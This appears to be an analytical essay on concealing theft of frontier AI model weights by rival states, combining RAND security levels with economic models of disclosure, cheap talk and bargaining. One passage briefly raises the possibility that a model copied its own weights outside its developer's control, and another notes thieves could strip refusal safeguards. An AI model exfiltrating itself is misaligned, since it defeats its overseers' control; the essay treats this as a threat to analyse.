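# Concealing the Theft of an AI Model When the Thief Is a Rival State

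## Who knows what after a model is stolen

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored in files, and anyone who gains access to the files can copy them. Weight theft means copying them without permission, whether by breaking into a network, recruiting an employee or getting into a building. For the most advanced models, this is a national security problem as well as a business one, because the strongest attackers are the intelligence services of other states.

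When a rival state (the thief state) steals a model from another state's companies, the victim state can announce the theft, tell a few other governments in confidence, or keep quiet. One ordinary reason for keeping quiet about a setback, to stop an adversary from learning of it, does not apply here because the thief state knew of the loss before the victim did. Silence can hide the theft only from third parties: allies, the domestic public, the legislature, investors and uninvolved states. After an internal accident, meaning a dangerous failure inside a state's own AI programme that no rival caused, silence can also keep the news from the rival.

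### What a thief gains and what it still lacks

The American research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a stolen copy is so valuable. Training a frontier model, one at the limit of current capabilities, takes huge amounts of computing, data and engineering. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights can skip all of that, and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the fixed structure the weights fit into, to run it. RAND put the cost of the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

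The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that thieves could also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that keep a company careful. The report adds that when a company releases a model's weights on purpose, nobody can recall them once others have downloaded them. The same is true of stolen weights, whether the theft is disclosed or kept secret.

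How far a theft would move a rival forward is less clear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the loss could amount to years of technological advantage. That looks high for the present contest between the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests. Stealing a model that is already on sale could at most close that gap. An unreleased model would be worth more. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, singles out models that a developer uses in-house to speed up its own AI research, because a lagging country could use a stolen copy the same way.

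Even then, the thief has to supply much of what it needs itself. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, so China would have much less computing power for running a copy. The copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on to later versions. If the half-year gap is any guide, the thief's own laboratories would catch up with a stolen public model in about six months anyway. Know-how is harder to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the techniques behind a model are scattered across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Banerjee agrees that a thief learns little from the weights alone about how to build the next model, but adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well.

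Distillation lets a developer acquire some of another model's abilities without holding its weights, by training its own model on the other's outputs. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse China-based companies of doing this to American models. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes of attack on weights, alongside break-ins and bribery, so a loose count of "model theft" can easily mix distillation with the theft of weights. The distinction matters for who knows what, because a developer can log the requests when someone distils a model through the developer's service, but can't see a stolen copy running on private machines.

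### How knowledge divides between the governments and everyone else

Suppose the victim has discovered the theft (detection), reached a judgement about who did it (attribution), and told nobody outside a small circle. Each party then knows the following.

| | Victim state | Thief state | Allies | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The theft | Knows | Knows, and knew first | Do not know, unless their own intelligence found it | Does not know |
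| Its detection | Knows | Uncertain | Do not know | Does not know |
| Its attribution | Has a judgement, firm or tentative | Knows who did it; uncertain whether the victim does | Do not know | Does not know |
| Its severity | Knows what the model can do; uncertain how much the thief copied and what for | Knows how much it copied and what for; still has to learn what the model can do | Do not know | Does not know |

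An accident that a government has noticed and kept to itself leaves the rival in much the same position as the allies.

| | State that had the accident | Rival state | Allies | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The accident | Knows | Does not know, unless it has spies in the programme or sees outward effects | Do not know, with the same exceptions | Does not know, unless the effects reach it |
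| Its detection | Knows | Does not know | Do not know | Does not know |
| Its attribution | Knows that its own system failed, once it has ruled out sabotage | Would know its own innocence if it heard of the event | Do not know | Does not know |
| Its severity | Knows best, perhaps not fully | Can only guess | Do not know | Does not know |

The thief already knows the model was stolen, but if the victim stays silent, the thief cannot be sure whether the victim has noticed the theft or guessed the right culprit.

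Can the thief infer anything from the fact that the victim has kept quiet? Only if victims that detect a theft tend to speak up. Let *p* be the thief's initial estimate that the victim has detected the theft, and *s* the chance that a victim which has detected one stays silent. A victim that has detected nothing is silent in any case. After hearing nothing, the thief should revise its estimate to

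*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

With an illustrative *p* of 0.5, if only one victim in five keeps quiet (*s* = 0.2), silence lowers the thief's estimate to about 0.17, and the thief can relax. If nine in ten keep quiet (*s* = 0.9), the estimate falls only to about 0.47, so the thief learns almost nothing from silence.

Some evidence suggests that *s* is high. RAND interviewed 32 experts, six of them national security officials, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, and it may not measure *s* exactly, because an official can know of an attack that his own side carried out and the victim never noticed. As for *p*, RAND also states that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, but it cites an earlier study of how long undisclosed software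 flaws survive, which is a related but different subject. Both points are consistent with a thief staying unsure for a long time.

A victim's actions can reveal that it has detected the theft, however. If a company abruptly cuts staff access, takes systems off the network and changes suppliers, an attentive thief will conclude that someone has noticed. Banerjee expects developers to tighten security after a theft, perhaps so much that the thief gets only one chance. A victim that wants to keep its detection secret must therefore either find a pretext for closing the intruder's route or leave it open for a while and risk losing the next model as well.

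The thief could also carelessly reveal the theft by offering the stolen model to outside users, because the developer could then test whether the model was its own. For instance, the developer could have trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. It couldn't run this test if the thief used the model only in its own offices. Banerjee also thinks the thief would suffer diplomatically if third parties learned of the theft. The two hostile governments would therefore share an interest in hiding it from everyone else, though the thief could still threaten to tell the victim's allies, which would matter if the two sides bargained.

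### When the thief does not already know

When a state steals a model, its leaders may not know about the theft. RAND describes leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies as each able to run more than a hundred serious operations a year, and a head of government is unlikely to hear about all of them. A spy service may also withhold news of a success until its analysts have tested what they took, or because it wants to keep the model for itself. The leaders dealing with the victim would then know no more about the theft than the victim's allies do, and they would learn from a public accusation what their own service had done.

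The gap in knowledge is wider when a contractor acts alone. Hackers who work part-time for a state can also steal for themselves. Banerjee considers whether such a thief could sell the weights to other countries for $100 million or more, but doubts they would be worth that much. Until such a sale, no government holds the stolen model, and the victim's silence also keeps potential buyers from learning that it is available.

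The thief may also be unsure what it has taken. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and some of the defences RAND recommends use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the system, so an intruder may get away with only part of a model and not know at first whether it can make that part work. RAND also recommends honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders. A thief that copied a decoy would wrongly believe it had stolen the model. In both cases the victim may know better than the thief how serious the loss is, and so have something to hide from the thief after all.

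A second rival that took no part in the theft is a third party. If China had stolen an American model, Russia would know only what its own spies had found out. Keeping the theft secret from Russia would work the same way as keeping it secret from an ally, and it might matter more, because a Russia that knew could attack the same weak point or try to get a copy from Beijing.

All of this also assumes that the victim has identified the right culprit. The thief might have been a disgruntled employee or an industrial spy. Banerjee also lists the possibility that the model copied its own weights to machines outside its developer's control. A victim that blames the wrong state and keeps quiet because "they know already" is unknowingly keeping the theft secret from that state.

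### RAND's security levels and the record so far

The usual scale for judging how likely a theft is comes from the same RAND study. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level should withstand.

| Level | A system at this level can probably stop | Examples of such attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
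| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual hackers, capable groups making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

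When it announced the study, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have a more than 80 percent chance. Those estimates assume a target protected only to security level 1, so they overstate an attacker's chances against a well-defended laboratory. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach security level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

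On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Reuters, in a dispatch carried by Daily Sabah, could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Statements on the record give firmer support. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that neither fully meets level 3. In an August risk report, Anthropic had conceded that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had yet reached the level required. This admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating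 because a company gains little by inventing such a weakness.

By RAND's definitions, a developer at level 3 is prepared for theft by criminals or its own staff, but not for a routine operation by a capable intelligence service. RAND introduces continuous monitoring for anomalies and frequent checks for intruders at level 3, and hardware protection for the monitoring logs only at level 4. A developer that has not completed these measures is easier to steal from and less likely to discover the theft. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow work on new models.

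No theft of an AI model by a rival state is on the public record. Bengio and colleagues state that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, involving Meta and the French company Mistral, but those models leaked onto the internet, so no government had a secret to keep. The accounts from late 2026 do not add a case. The Greek business site Newmoney notes that the December rating measures how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has taken a model. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that in October Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside them. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns access, which a spy could have for years without taking the weights.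 The lack of public cases is consistent with no state having stolen a frontier model, but also with a state having stolen one and the victim having either missed it or kept quiet.

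## Formal models of silence toward allies and the public

An ally that has heard nothing about a theft must decide what the silence means. Economists have studied the same problem since about 1980, usually with sellers and buyers or managers and investors rather than governments. Their answers depend mainly on whether the silent party could have proved good news if it had any, and on who else would hear what it disclosed.

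### When silence amounts to a confession

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the basic result with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number. He can be vague about it but cannot lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he says that a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box, so any seller with apples does best by giving the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Once the sellers with the fullest boxes disclose their numbers, buyers lower their estimates for the unlabelled boxes, so the sellers with the next-fullest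 boxes disclose theirs too, until only empty boxes are unlabelled.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar theorem for a salesman who can report or withhold each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify any. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they assume that the missing data are very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

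If this reasoning carried over to AI models, concealing a theft from an ally would be pointless. States whose weights were safe would prove it so that the ally would keep trusting them and sharing secrets, and the ally would assume that any state offering no proof had had its model stolen.

Both results need strong assumptions, though. Grossman's seller makes statements that anyone can check for free after the sale, such as the number of apples, but not a promise that the product will make the buyer happy. Milgrom concedes that his buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests relaxing this assumption by letting the amount of data the salesman holds vary in a way that buyers can't check, but leaves that to others.

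### Dye's reason why silence can stay cheap

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's earnings. Later writers took from him the explanation that investors do not know whether a manager has any news. A manager without news cannot prove that he has none, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news by staying silent.

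Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, set this out in a form that is easy to calculate with. A sender has news with probability *p*. He discloses it if it is better than what the audience would believe after silence, and otherwise pretends to have none. Let *F* be the chance that his news, if he has any, is bad enough to hide. After silence, the probability that he really has no news is

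(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *pF*).

The audience's belief is then a weighted average of its prior belief and what the hidden news would typically show, with this probability as the weight on the prior. With an illustrative *F* of 0.4, if senders have news half the time, a silent sender has no news with probability 0.71, and silence does him little harm. If senders have news 95 percent of the time, that probability falls to 0.12. If they always have news, it falls to zero and unravelling returns.

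A theft is easier to hide than bad earnings because the manager in Dye's model can at least prove good news when he has it, whereas a state usually can't prove that its weights are intact. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a skilled intruder may have altered logs that show no breach. The state may itself be wrong about whether its weights are safe, since RAND judges that most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years. An ally therefore can't tell from a state's silence whether the state has lost nothing, has missed a theft or is hiding one.

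Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat being unable to prove something as an infinite cost of disclosing it. If the cost is randomly either zero or infinite, their general theory reduces to Dye's. A state that had suffered no theft would nearly always face the infinite cost. They also show that unravelling can survive when costs are positive but finite, especially if very bad outcomes are common, because silence then looks so damaging that senders disclose despite the cost. A state that had lost only an outdated model might therefore admit it if its ally would otherwise fear that the newest one had been stolen.

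The timing of such an admission can reveal earlier concealment. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that if bad news first reaches the market from another source and managers then release information showing that it is less bad than feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding that information. A government that answered a leaked report of a theft at once, with proof that the thief got only an old model, would likewise reveal that it had been withholding what it knew.

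### What an audit would change

Suppose an ally puts the chance that a rival has stolen its partner's best model at 0.20. (The probabilities and payoffs in the worked examples are illustrative.) If states whose models are safe cannot prove it, every state stays silent whether or not its model has been stolen, and the ally's estimate remains 0.20.

Now suppose that independent auditors can inspect a developer's systems. Of the intact states, 80 percent could pass the audit and would publish the result. No robbed state could pass. The silent states then consist of all the robbed ones, with a probability of 0.20, and the fifth of the intact ones that could not pass, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The ally's estimate after silence becomes

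0.20 / (0.20 + 0.16) ≈ 0.56.

Silence has become almost three times as incriminating, though the state's behaviour after a theft has not changed. How incriminating silence is depends on how many innocent states can clear themselves.

| Share of intact states that pass and publish | Chance of theft, given silence |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

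The assumption that no robbed state could pass the audit is optimistic about the auditors' ability. If they missed half of all thefts, the ally's estimate of the probability of theft after silence would be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.16), or about 0.38. A published pass would lower the ally's initial estimate only from 0.20 to about 0.14. When an audit can't find a careful intruder, silence is weaker evidence of theft and a pass is weaker evidence against it.

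It also matters who controls the auditor's report. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) includes the case of a sender who hires a trusted certifier but can block his report, unlike a sender who must reveal whatever she finds. A government would probably want this option. An ally that sees no report would not know whether the government had skipped the audit or suppressed the result.

Expense can keep states from seeking proof at all. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), a sender pays to gather evidence and then chooses whether to pay an outside firm to certify it. If either cost is too high, she gathers nothing, even when she could do so in secret. If evidence is cheap enough and the certification fee is fairly low, she always gathers some. When she gathers it in secret, the audience does at least as well with a small fee as with free certification. An AI developer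 may worry less about the fee than about giving auditors deep access to its systems or publishing a detailed report that could help the next intruder. If the fee or these risks deter developers from seeking proof, the ally is back at 0.20.

### One speaker and two audiences

A state with bad news usually has several audiences that would respond to it differently. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analysed the simplest case, which experimenters have since tested in the laboratory. A speaker knows which of two situations is true. Two listeners don't, and each must choose between two actions, one suited to each situation. The speaker's statements are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them, they bind nobody and they cannot serve as proof. A listener should believe them only if the speaker has no reason to lie.

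Call the listeners the ally and the public. Let *v*₁ be what the speaker gains if the ally correctly believes that a theft has happened, compared with wrongly believing that the weights are safe. Let *v*₂ be the gain if the ally correctly believes that the weights are safe, compared with wrongly believing in a theft. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the same quantities for the public. A negative number means that the speaker would rather deceive that audience. Truthful statements are then credible

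- to the ally in private, if *v*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ ≥ 0;
- to the public alone, if *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *w*₂ ≥ 0;
- to both at once, if *v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

The last condition adds the speaker's payoffs from the two audiences because a public statement gives both the same belief, so the speaker can't be honest with one and lie to the other.

| | Truthful talk to the ally | Truthful talk to the public | Truthful talk to both |
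| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model stolen | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Model intact | +2 | +1 | +3 |

When speaking privately to its ally, a state whose model has been stolen gains 3 by disclosing the theft, because the ally can then tighten its own defences and help trace the copy. A state whose model has not been stolen would lose 2 by inventing a theft, because the ally would needlessly stop sharing secrets. Neither kind of state has a motive to lie, so the ally can believe what it is told.

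By admitting the theft publicly, the robbed state would still gain 3 through the ally but lose 5 through the public, perhaps in hearings, lost investment and demands for retaliation. Because this is a net loss of 2, it prefers to deny the theft. A state whose model had not been stolen would truthfully issue the same denial, so neither the ally nor the public learns anything from it.

Farrell and Gibbons use the term "subversion" for cases where the public's presence prevents communication that would have worked with the ally alone. Their example is summit meetings, where leaders who had to negotiate entirely in public might only posture. With other payoffs, the second audience can make the speaker more believable, which they call "discipline".

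| Case | Ally (stolen, intact) | Public (stolen, intact) | Sum (stolen, intact) | Where truthful talk is credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full communication | +3, +2 | +1, +1 | +4, +3 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | +3, +2 | −2, +1 | +1, +3 | To the ally in private, and in public |
| Subversion | +3, +2 | −5, +1 | −2, +3 | Only to the ally in private |
| Mutual discipline | −1, +2 | +3, −1 | +2, +1 | Only in public |
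| No communication | −1, +2 | −5, +1 | −6, +3 | Nowhere |

Mutual discipline could arise when a government wants its ally to think it is secure and its own legislature to think it is vulnerable, since the legislature might then pay for better security. In private, the government would play down a theft to the ally and exaggerate it to the legislature. A public statement reaches both, so the two temptations offset each other and listeners can believe the statement.

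The case for confidential notification therefore depends on two conditions. First, the public's reaction must do more harm than the ally's help does good. With the ally at +3, a public loss of 2 would leave an open announcement credible, and a private channel would be unnecessary on these grounds. Second, the ally's help must outweigh any harm it does in anger. If the ally would first respond by ending intelligence sharing, *v*₁ could fall to −1, and a private denial would then be no more credible than a public one. The table can't show which case is realistic, and the answer probably differs from one alliance to another.

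An outcome in which the ally ignores everything it hears is also always possible. Farrell and Gibbons consider this implausible when truthful talk could work, because the speaker can point out his incentives. A robbed state could tell its ally that it gains from being believed only if the theft is real. When the public's presence keeps open talk from working, they expect the speaker to tell one audience privately and leave the other uninformed, provided that both audiences would act as if the same situation were true if they heard nothing.

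That proviso affects how much private notice is worth. Suppose the ally and the public would each carry on as normal at a 0.20 chance of theft. Private notice then gains a robbed state 3 compared with silence, and gains an intact state nothing. If the ally is nervous enough to take precautions at 0.20, the robbed state gets the 3 even if it stays silent, and an honest private channel instead benefits the intact state, which can gain 2 by reassuring the ally. A state that tells its ally only about thefts, and never credibly reassures it, would miss that benefit.

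Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when someone who could have spoken publicly chooses to speak privately. A sudden request for a closed meeting about AI security would alarm an ally before the meeting began, and the meeting might alert outsiders who noticed it. Regular briefings, held whether or not anything has happened, would avoid this. Farrell and Gibbons also note that a listener may prefer others to think she has not been told. An ally whose parliament would demand action might well ask to be told through a deniable channel.

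Modeling severity requires a richer theory, because the speaker in their two-situation setting reveals everything or nothing. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) let the truth lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which could represent how serious a theft was. Each listener has a bias, which is how far she would overreact or underreact from the speaker's point of view. In one example, a listener with no bias learns everything in private, while a listener with a bias of ½ learns nothing. A public statement works as if addressed to a single listener with the average bias, here ¼, which is just enough to make it uninformative. If the second listener's bias were smaller, a public statement would convey some information. They find that combining public and private messages often conveys more than either alone. For instance, a government might announce publicly whether a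 security incident was minor or serious, and tell the ally privately which model it involved.

### The thief as an audience

In Farrell and Gibbons's analysis, a listener can be left out if her best action never depends on her beliefs, because the speaker doesn't have to worry about her reaction. The thief can also be left out, because it already knows it has the weights and an announcement of the theft can't change that belief. What the thief does because it has the weights is the same whether the victim confesses or denies the theft, so it affects the victim's payoff equally in both cases and doesn't change which is better.

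Detection is different, because the thief does not know whether the victim has noticed the theft. A public admission would reveal this, and the thief may respond by abandoning its route into the network, destroying evidence or hurrying to use the copy before anyone interferes. If that response lowers the victim's payoff by 1, the payoff from a public admission falls from −2 to −3. But a victim that wants to warn the thief off may gain from showing that it detected the theft, and a gain of 2 would be enough to make the public statement credible.

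Public audits can help the thief judge whether the victim has noticed the theft. Suppose the thief thinks there is an even chance that the victim has. Suppose also that victims who have noticed never publish a passed audit, while those who haven't do so 80 percent of the time, because the auditors miss the theft too. If a pass is published, the thief can conclude that its operation is still secret. If no report appears, its estimate of detection rises from 0.50 to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10), or about 0.83. Without audits, as the previous section's formula showed, silence could only lower that estimate. A state that wants to reassure its allies through audits while hiding its detective work from the thief would do better to show the results only to those allies.

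After an internal accident, the rival usually doesn't know what happened, so it counts as a full third audience. Public candour is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its harms across the ally, the public and the rival together. If the ally and public payoffs were the same as in the theft example and the rival's knowledge reduced the total by another 2, the total for an accident would be −4. With these payoffs, a leak from the ally would also be more harmful than after a theft, since the rival could learn something new from it.

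### Leaks, evidence and repeated dealings

If a private notice to an ally leaks to the public with probability *q*, telling the ally about a theft is worth 3 − 5*q* in the example. The notice stays credible as long as *q* is no more than 0.6, and at *q* = 1 it is equivalent to a public announcement, worth −2. Telling more allies raises the chance of a leak. If each ally has an independent 10 percent chance of leaking, telling eight gives a 57 percent chance of at least one leak, and telling nine gives 61 percent. With the ninth ally, the notice is no longer credible unless that ally's help adds to the original +3. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) likewise places leaky private channels between private and public communication.

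If several allies must be told, the victim also has to decide whether to brief them separately or together. *Going Public* (2026) considers a group deciding collectively on a project, and shows that any outcome a principal can achieve with separate private messages can also be achieved with a message that everyone hears. The common message is less flexible but more credible. "Everyone" here means the people making the decision, so for allies deciding on joint sanctions, the result favours a single closed briefing over separate calls.

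News can also reach the ally without passing through the victim, from the developer's staff, the ally's own spies or the thief. Kartik and colleagues find that the effect of other possible sources depends on whether speaking or hiding costs the sender more. As an example of a cost of hiding, they cite the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. When hiding costs more, a sender at the margin between the two hides only because silence leaves the audience with too favourable a view of him. Other sources tend to correct that view, so he discloses more. When speaking costs more, silence leaves the audience with too unfavourable a view of the marginal sender, and he can rely on others to correct it. If neither carries a net cost, other sources make no difference. A government worried about exposing its defences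 might therefore disclose less as more outsiders learn of the theft. The model doesn't fit this case exactly, because its senders each hold separate evidence and all speak at once, whereas a leaked briefing passes on the victim's own words.

A victim can also prove more than cheap-talk models allow. It may have forensic records of an intrusion, so a theft is easier to prove than the absence of one. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, reworked Farrell and Gibbons's comparison of public and private communication for speakers who can certify their statements. Mutual discipline no longer occurs, but mutual subversion can, meaning that each audience would learn the full truth in private but not in public. Farrell and Gibbons had shown that this is impossible with cheap talk. Koessler adds that under mutual subversion the speaker is always better off communicating in public, while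 in other situations either setting may be better for the speaker, so a government won't necessarily choose the one in which its ally would learn most.

When a victim both wants help and can prove a theft, the ally can treat its silence as evidence that no theft occurred. Suppose the ally initially puts the chance of theft at 0.20, half of all victims detect the theft, and all who detect it notify the ally. Silence then lowers the chance of theft to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 0.11. The remaining risk comes entirely from undetected thefts, so a promise of candour cannot remove it.

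Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which the models of Grossman and of Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out. If being exposed as a liar would damage future trust in a state, a robbed state in the example would stop publicly denying the theft once the expected loss from being caught reached 2, for instance a one-in-four chance of losing 8. States whose weights had not been stolen could then deny a theft and be believed, and allies would start to treat a refusal to comment as an admission. A government can avoid that inference by refusing to comment on any alleged theft, true or false. This policy protects its secrets without a lie, but prevents it from publicly reassuring anyone when the weights are safe.

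Past conduct can also help or harm a private channel. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), senders give something up to send private messages that sometimes leak, and later participants can see the record. Full cooperation becomes self-sustaining after a leaked success, as does distrust after a leaked failure. By analogy, trust in later confidential notices of a theft could depend on how the first one to become public turned out.

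A state that has been candid in the past may not remain so. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2022), in *The Kind of Silence*, study managers who choose over time between reporting all their news and reporting only news above a threshold. Investors reward candour with a higher valuation, but a candid manager may later exploit that reputation by starting to withhold. He can remain candid throughout if private news arrives rarely, but the more often it arrives, the sooner he switches. The managers in the model must also report on fixed dates, which may not be true of a state whose AI model has been stolen. Still, the result suggests that an ally should worry most about a partner's candour when intrusions are frequent.

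## Formal models of bargaining after a theft and after an accident

A victim and a thief may still have to negotiate, such as over limits on AI development, chip exports or what happens to the stolen copy. What each can get depends on what both expect to happen if the talks fail. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) set out a simple model of such bargaining. He asked why states ever fight, since both sides lose something in a war and could avoid those losses by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

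In his illustration, two people bargain over $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

More generally, let two states divide something worth 1, and let *x* be the victim state's share. If talks fail, a contest decides the matter. Fearon had war in mind, but the contest could also be sanctions, sabotage and an unrestrained race. The victim wins everything with probability *p*, which measures its strength, and each side loses *c* whoever wins. The victim expects *p* − *c* from the contest, so it accepts no less than that in a deal. The rival expects 1 − *p* − *c*, so it concedes no more than *p* + *c*. Both prefer any *x* between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c*, the bargaining range, to a contest. This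 requires that the states can divide the stake finely, that they don't enjoy gambling, and that they realise there is only one true value of *p*, even if they disagree about it.

Fearon gives two main explanations for why states sometimes miss a deal that both would prefer. States have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Both explanations apply to stolen models, but concealment works differently in each.

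### An accident the rival has not heard about

Suppose *c* is 0.1 and a state's strength, *p*, is 0.7, so the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. (The numbers here and in later examples are illustrations, not estimates.) An accident then disables the state's best AI system and cuts *p* to 0.6. The true range is now 0.5 to 0.7, but the rival still believes *p* is 0.7 and may concede up to 0.8 instead of 0.7. If the rival makes the offers, it will offer 0.6, which it thinks is the least the state would accept, instead of 0.5. In both cases, concealing the accident is worth 0.1 to the state.

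Hiding the accident also makes a deal easier to reach because it widens the range of terms both sides would accept. The state would now accept 0.5 or more, and the rival would concede up to 0.8. But if the rival finds out, it can demand new terms or abandon the deal.

A careful rival would allow for accidents it hasn't heard about. Suppose that one state in five has had an accident and that all of them hide it. The average strength is then 0.68, and the rival concedes up to 0.78. A state that has had an accident still gains 0.08, while a state that hasn't loses 0.02. Because there are four states without an accident for every one with, these gains and losses cancel out. Concealment therefore doesn't hurt a careful rival on average, but it does hurt the states that haven't had an accident.

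Those states can't solve the problem by saying that all is well, because this is cheap talk and every state would say it. Fearon showed that unless the rival chooses its demand at random, it will make the same demand whatever it hears. Costly signals can convey more. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliance treaties. An AI programme could stage a difficult public demonstration that a state with a disabled system couldn't match.

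### A theft that both governments know about

Suppose a theft, rather than an accident, cuts *p* from 0.7 to 0.6. The thief knows this, so it concedes at most 0.7 whatever the victim says, and the victim gains nothing from the thief by hiding the theft.

A victim may still gain by staying silent about whether it has *detected* the theft. A victim that has missed the theft thinks its strength is 0.7 and refuses anything below 0.6, while one that has noticed would accept as little as 0.5. Suppose the thief can make one final offer and doesn't know which victim it faces. If it offers 0.6, either victim will accept and the thief keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 when the victim has noticed, but ends up in a contest worth only 0.3 to it when the victim has not. The lower offer is better for the thief only if it thinks the chance of detection is above one half.

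A victim that has detected a theft of this size may therefore want the thief to think it doesn't know, because it could then get 0.6 instead of 0.5. The state in the first example gained the same amount by hiding its accident. But if the victim tightens its security, it could reveal that it knows, and pretending not to know helps only if the theft was fairly small.

### When the victim has missed a large theft

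Suppose that an undetected theft cuts *p* to 0.4. The thief will concede at most 0.5, but the victim still believes that *p* is 0.7 and insists on at least 0.6. The talks fail, even though both sides would prefer a deal giving the victim any share between 0.3 and 0.5 to a contest, which is worth 0.3 to the victim and 0.5 to the thief. A deal at 0.4, for example, would give them 0.4 and 0.6. With equal costs, talks fail whenever the victim overestimates *p* by more than 2*c*. In this example, the victim overestimates *p* by 0.3, and 2*c* is 0.2.

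The thief could try to correct the mistake by telling the victim how strong it has become. Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows why this is difficult. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan for winning by revealing it.

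A thief has the same difficulty. If it only claims to have the model, the victim can dismiss the claim as a bluff. Sharing a sample of the weights would be convincing, but it would amount to a confession and prompt the victim to look for the intruder.

The victim might also work out the truth by suspecting that the thief knows something when it turns down generous terms. Fearon doubts that leaders reason this way. He knew of no clear case in which leaders saw an opponent hold firm in a crisis and concluded that their own side was militarily weaker than they had thought, though they often revise their view of how determined an opponent is. The victim would probably conclude that the thief was being obstinate and hold out for 0.6.

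If the victim then discovers the theft, it will accept anything above 0.3, and a deal becomes possible. But a thief that doesn't know about the discovery still expects the victim to insist on 0.6, and may see no point in making an offer. The victim can solve this by telling the thief privately that it has detected the theft. The thief has good reason to believe the message, because the victim is admitting that it has less to bargain with, and a state that had lost nothing would gain little by claiming a theft. The victim can add details of the intrusion to show that it is not just testing a suspicion.

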